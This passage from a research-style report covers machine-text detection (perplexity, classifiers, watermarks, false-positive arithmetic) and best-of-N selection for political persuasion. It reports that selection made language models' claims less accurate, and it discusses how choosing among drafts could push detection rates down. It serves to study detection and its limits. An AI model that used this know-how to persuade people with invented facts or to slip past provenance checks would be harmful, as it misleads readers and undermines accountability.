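Reviewers whose own reviews resembled one another were easier for five of the six models to imitate. This suggests that several speeches would work better as samples than a mixture of speeches and emails, though the study did not test that. An unusual style made no clear difference. The 100 reviewers were among the most consistent of the 2,144 the researchers considered, so most people would probably be harder to imitate.

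These results also suggest a limit on what voting can add. Every model except Gemini succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts, so a set of five drafts would seldom contain a good imitation for the judge to choose.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Selection for persuasion has been tested on a much larger scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between people the model tried to persuade and a control group.

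The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. They then applied best-of-N at each turn: the model in the conversation wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the trained model picked one. An average conversation had seven turns, so it required at least 84 candidates.

With two Llama 3.1 models, selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

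Commercial models gained much less. Choosing among 12 candidates made no measurable difference, and choosing among 20 added 0.80 points. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models gave more consistent replies, which left the judge less to choose between.

Selection also led the Llama models to make 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the share that fact-checking rated as accurate fell by 2.22 points. Across the experiments, instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, at about 0.30 points per claim. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain in persuasion, so the judge was probably also selecting for something else.

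The persuasive effect does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. The false claims look more like a side effect of including many facts. A campaigner may therefore be able to check every claim in a letter without making it much less convincing.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The Llama models gained roughly as much from choosing among 12 replies, but the instruction requires only one reply. Like selection, it reduced accuracy, in some cases by much more. Claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time with this instruction and 78% with others.

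These were conversations with models available by May 2025, and conversations differ from letters. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. But letters are likely to have the same problem with accuracy. Suppose four drafts of the library letter argue from experience and the fifth states that reading scores rose 40% after the library opened. A judge asked for the most convincing letter may well choose the fifth, even if the model invented the number. The campaigner should check the facts in every draft before the vote and check the winning draft again afterward.

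### How detectors work

A detector can look for signs that a machine wrote a text in several ways. One is to measure how predictable the words are. The detector runs the text through a language model, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and combines them into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model assigns every token a probability of one in ten. Machine text tends to score lower than human text, because a model usually picks words to which models assign high probability. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found this pattern in answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. Perplexity separated those answers from human ones with an AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a more machine-like score than a random human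 text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some people also write predictably, especially in formal letters, so the detector can mistake their writing for machine text.

DetectGPT, a related program, makes small changes to a text and checks whether the text becomes less probable under a language model. The probability tends to fall if the model wrote the text, but often doesn't if a person did.

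Trained classifiers learn from texts whose source is known. The five that Baidya and colleagues trained had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on texts like those in their training data, but all five did worse on texts from a different collection. Models often write longer answers than people do, and a classifier could have scored well by counting words, so the researchers matched the lengths of the human and machine texts in the training data.

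A language model can also act as the detector when a prompt asks it whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In tests by Baidya and colleagues, this worked less well than trained classifiers, with GPT-4o-mini reaching an AUROC of 0.909 on one collection. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark by Qing, Wu and colleagues, similarly found that the models it tested generally failed unless the prompt included examples or a description of machine style. The newest models are far better at this.

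Watermarks work differently, because the company that runs the model has to add them. In a common design, the program that draws each token slightly favors some tokens over others in a pattern set by a secret key. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a program with the key can detect it. A watermark detector recognizes only text from systems that add its watermark. If a model with a watermark wrote five toasts, all five would carry it, including the one selected.

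### What a detection rate leaves out

A detector that labels every text as machine-written has a detection rate of 100%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags.

Suppose a school runs a detector on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and it catches 90 of those. How useful the result is depends on how many of the 900 human-written essays the detector also flags.

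| False positive rate | Human essays flagged | Share of all flagged essays that are human |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.1% |

In general, if a machine wrote a share π of the texts, and the detector has a detection rate t and a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − π) / (f(1 − π) + tπ)

The rarer machine-written essays are, the larger this share becomes. If a machine had written only 10 of the 1,000 essays, a false positive rate of 1% would mean that about half of the flagged essays were written by people.

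Accuracy and AUROC don't show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that the errors of a detector with 85% accuracy may include both missed machine texts and false accusations. They mention one study in which a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine research abstracts, and others that found more false positives among people writing in a second language. A low average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of writers. Geng and Poibeau conclude that a detector's result should serve only as a reference and should not decide a case, which seems right for any case that could end in punishment.

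In May 2026, a writer in contention for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of having used AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether a machine had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The accusation did not hold up, and the story won the prize.

### How much the generating prompt matters

The two-stage procedure is a prompting method, so detection results for other kinds of prompt give some indication of what to expect. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) generated 504,000 texts with seven models and six types of prompt, covering abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. They trained a separate detector for each combination and tested it on the others.

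The detectors were almost perfect on the type of prompt they were trained on. Accuracy dropped to between 80% and 89% when a detector trained on the hardest type was tested on the others, or when one trained on another type was tested on the hardest. The remaining types made little difference to accuracy. In one of these, the model revised its own text for up to three rounds, which makes it the closest of the six types to the two-stage procedure.

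Changing the genre reduced the detectors' accuracy more than changing the prompt did. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles, where guessing would give 50%. Xia and colleagues also compared the detectors' results with 80 features of the language, such as pronouns and verb tenses. Some features tracked the errors closely for a particular model and genre, but none explained them in general.

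Results on the Chinese benchmark are similar. Qing and colleagues tested detectors on academic texts generated from a fuller and a simplified prompt. After training, their larger classifier had an AUROC of 0.987 on GPT-4o's texts from the fuller prompt and 0.969 on those from the simplified one. Genre and the generating model affected detection more than the prompt did. ImBD, an existing detector, scored 0.91 on school compositions and 0.80 on news, and texts by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, were the hardest to detect.

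These studies used ordinary prompts, but deliberate changes to a text can make it harder to detect. PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, runs a contest in which teams submit detectors as working software and the organizers test them on texts the teams have not seen. In 2025, participants in a partner project, ELOQUENT, supplied altered texts to try to defeat those detectors. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) announced that the task would continue, along with a new one on watermarks. In the new task, teams mark an existing text, the organizers alter it automatically in ways the teams don't know about, and the teams' software then has to find the mark. The paper was written before the contest, so it contains no scores.

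### The newest models as detectors

Detection has improved quickly, and results from 2024 or 2025 can be badly out of date. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 language models on one text at a time, without web access or examples. Each model judged separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, compared with 91% for Claude Fable 5.2.

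The table shows how often several detectors were right in four situations. Pangram 4.1 is a commercial detector that judges only prose, and its makers define edited text differently, so the researchers did not score it on the third row.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Carbon | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prose in a fully human text | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
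| Machine prose in a fully machine text | 96.5% | 98.6% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Machine prose with human ideas | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.6% | not scored |
| Machine ideas in human prose | 98.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% | not applicable |

The last two rows matter most for a procedure that separates planning from writing. Desai and colleagues define the ideas as what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order, which is more or less what a plan contains. These detectors miss the machine prose about a fifth of the time when a person supplies the plan and a model writes the toast. When the roles are reversed, Fable 5.2 can usually still identify the source of the ideas, although that result seems to rest on only about 50 texts.

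On the full set of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, a false positive rate of 0.01%, and Pangram flagged none. A difference of one error is too small to separate the two, since Gemini's true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%. GPT-6.1 Sol was almost as good and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

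The false positive rate was higher on newer texts. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labeled human, about fifty times its earlier rate. Nobody independently confirmed who wrote those articles, so some may be machine-written. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, a potential conflict of interest when Pangram's labels are treated as correct.

Asking for evidence before the verdict made the models more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol improved by more than 10 points at recognizing human ideas in machine prose. Some of the judges described earlier did better when they gave the verdict first or gave no evidence at all, so the best order probably depends on the model and the question.

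The same models can often identify the source of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Identifying a human author is much harder, but Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. It also found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and behind 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

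Success in identifying an author depended on how much of their writing was probably in the model's training data. Opus 5.5 did not identify any of 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it. Fable 5.2's reported confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. When it reported a confidence of 25% or more, it named the correct author 87% of the time. For people who have published a lot, a pseudonym now offers much less protection than it used to.

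Changing "Elon Musk" to "Mark2" in the 2024 experiment may have hidden his identity from Llama 3, but a current model might well recognize him from the transcript alone and draw on everything else by him in its training data. A repeat of the experiment would need a speaker whose words are not online and a stricter test than telling that speaker apart from four others.

### Detectors and selected text

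No published study appears to isolate the effect of the two-stage procedure on detectors. Chen and Moscholios tested whether paragraphs sounded like one man, and Xia and colleagues compared six types of prompt, none of which includes a vote.

Choosing among drafts by vote could make the final text easier or harder to detect. A judge that favors machine-written prose, like the one Tutone and colleagues tested, may pick the most machine-like of five toasts, which would be easier to detect than a random draft. Voting on some other quality could lead to a winner that is harder to detect.

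The closest evidence is old and concerns human readers. Geng and Poibeau describe a 2021 study by Köbis and Mossink in which people could reliably recognize GPT-2's poems, but struggled when a person had selected the poems. The generator was the same in both cases, so readers' performance on its average output was a poor guide to their performance on the selected poems.

A detector tested only on random outputs may perform differently on selected ones. Suppose it misses a share m of a model's drafts. If someone chooses one of N independent drafts by any rule, the chance that the detector misses the chosen draft is at most 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ, which is the chance that it misses at least one of the N. With m = 3% and N = 5, this limit is 14%. A detector that catches 97% of random drafts could therefore catch anywhere from 86% to nearly 100% of drafts selected from five.

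With two votes, the share of drafts that the detector misses could rise even further, in theory by a factor of up to 25, from 3% to 75%. This is because the vote on plans can make a given plan up to five times as common, and the vote on drafts can do the same for a given draft. An increase that large is very unlikely with an ordinary ballot, but a test on random drafts can't rule it out.

Selection does not affect the false positive rate, because that rate depends only on human texts. An evaluator can therefore set the detector's threshold once, using human texts of the same genre, and compare detection rates at that threshold. Each run should supply two texts, the winning draft and a single draft generated from the same request by ordinary prompting. With 400 runs and a detection rate near 97%, each rate would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, small enough to reveal a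 drop to 90%.
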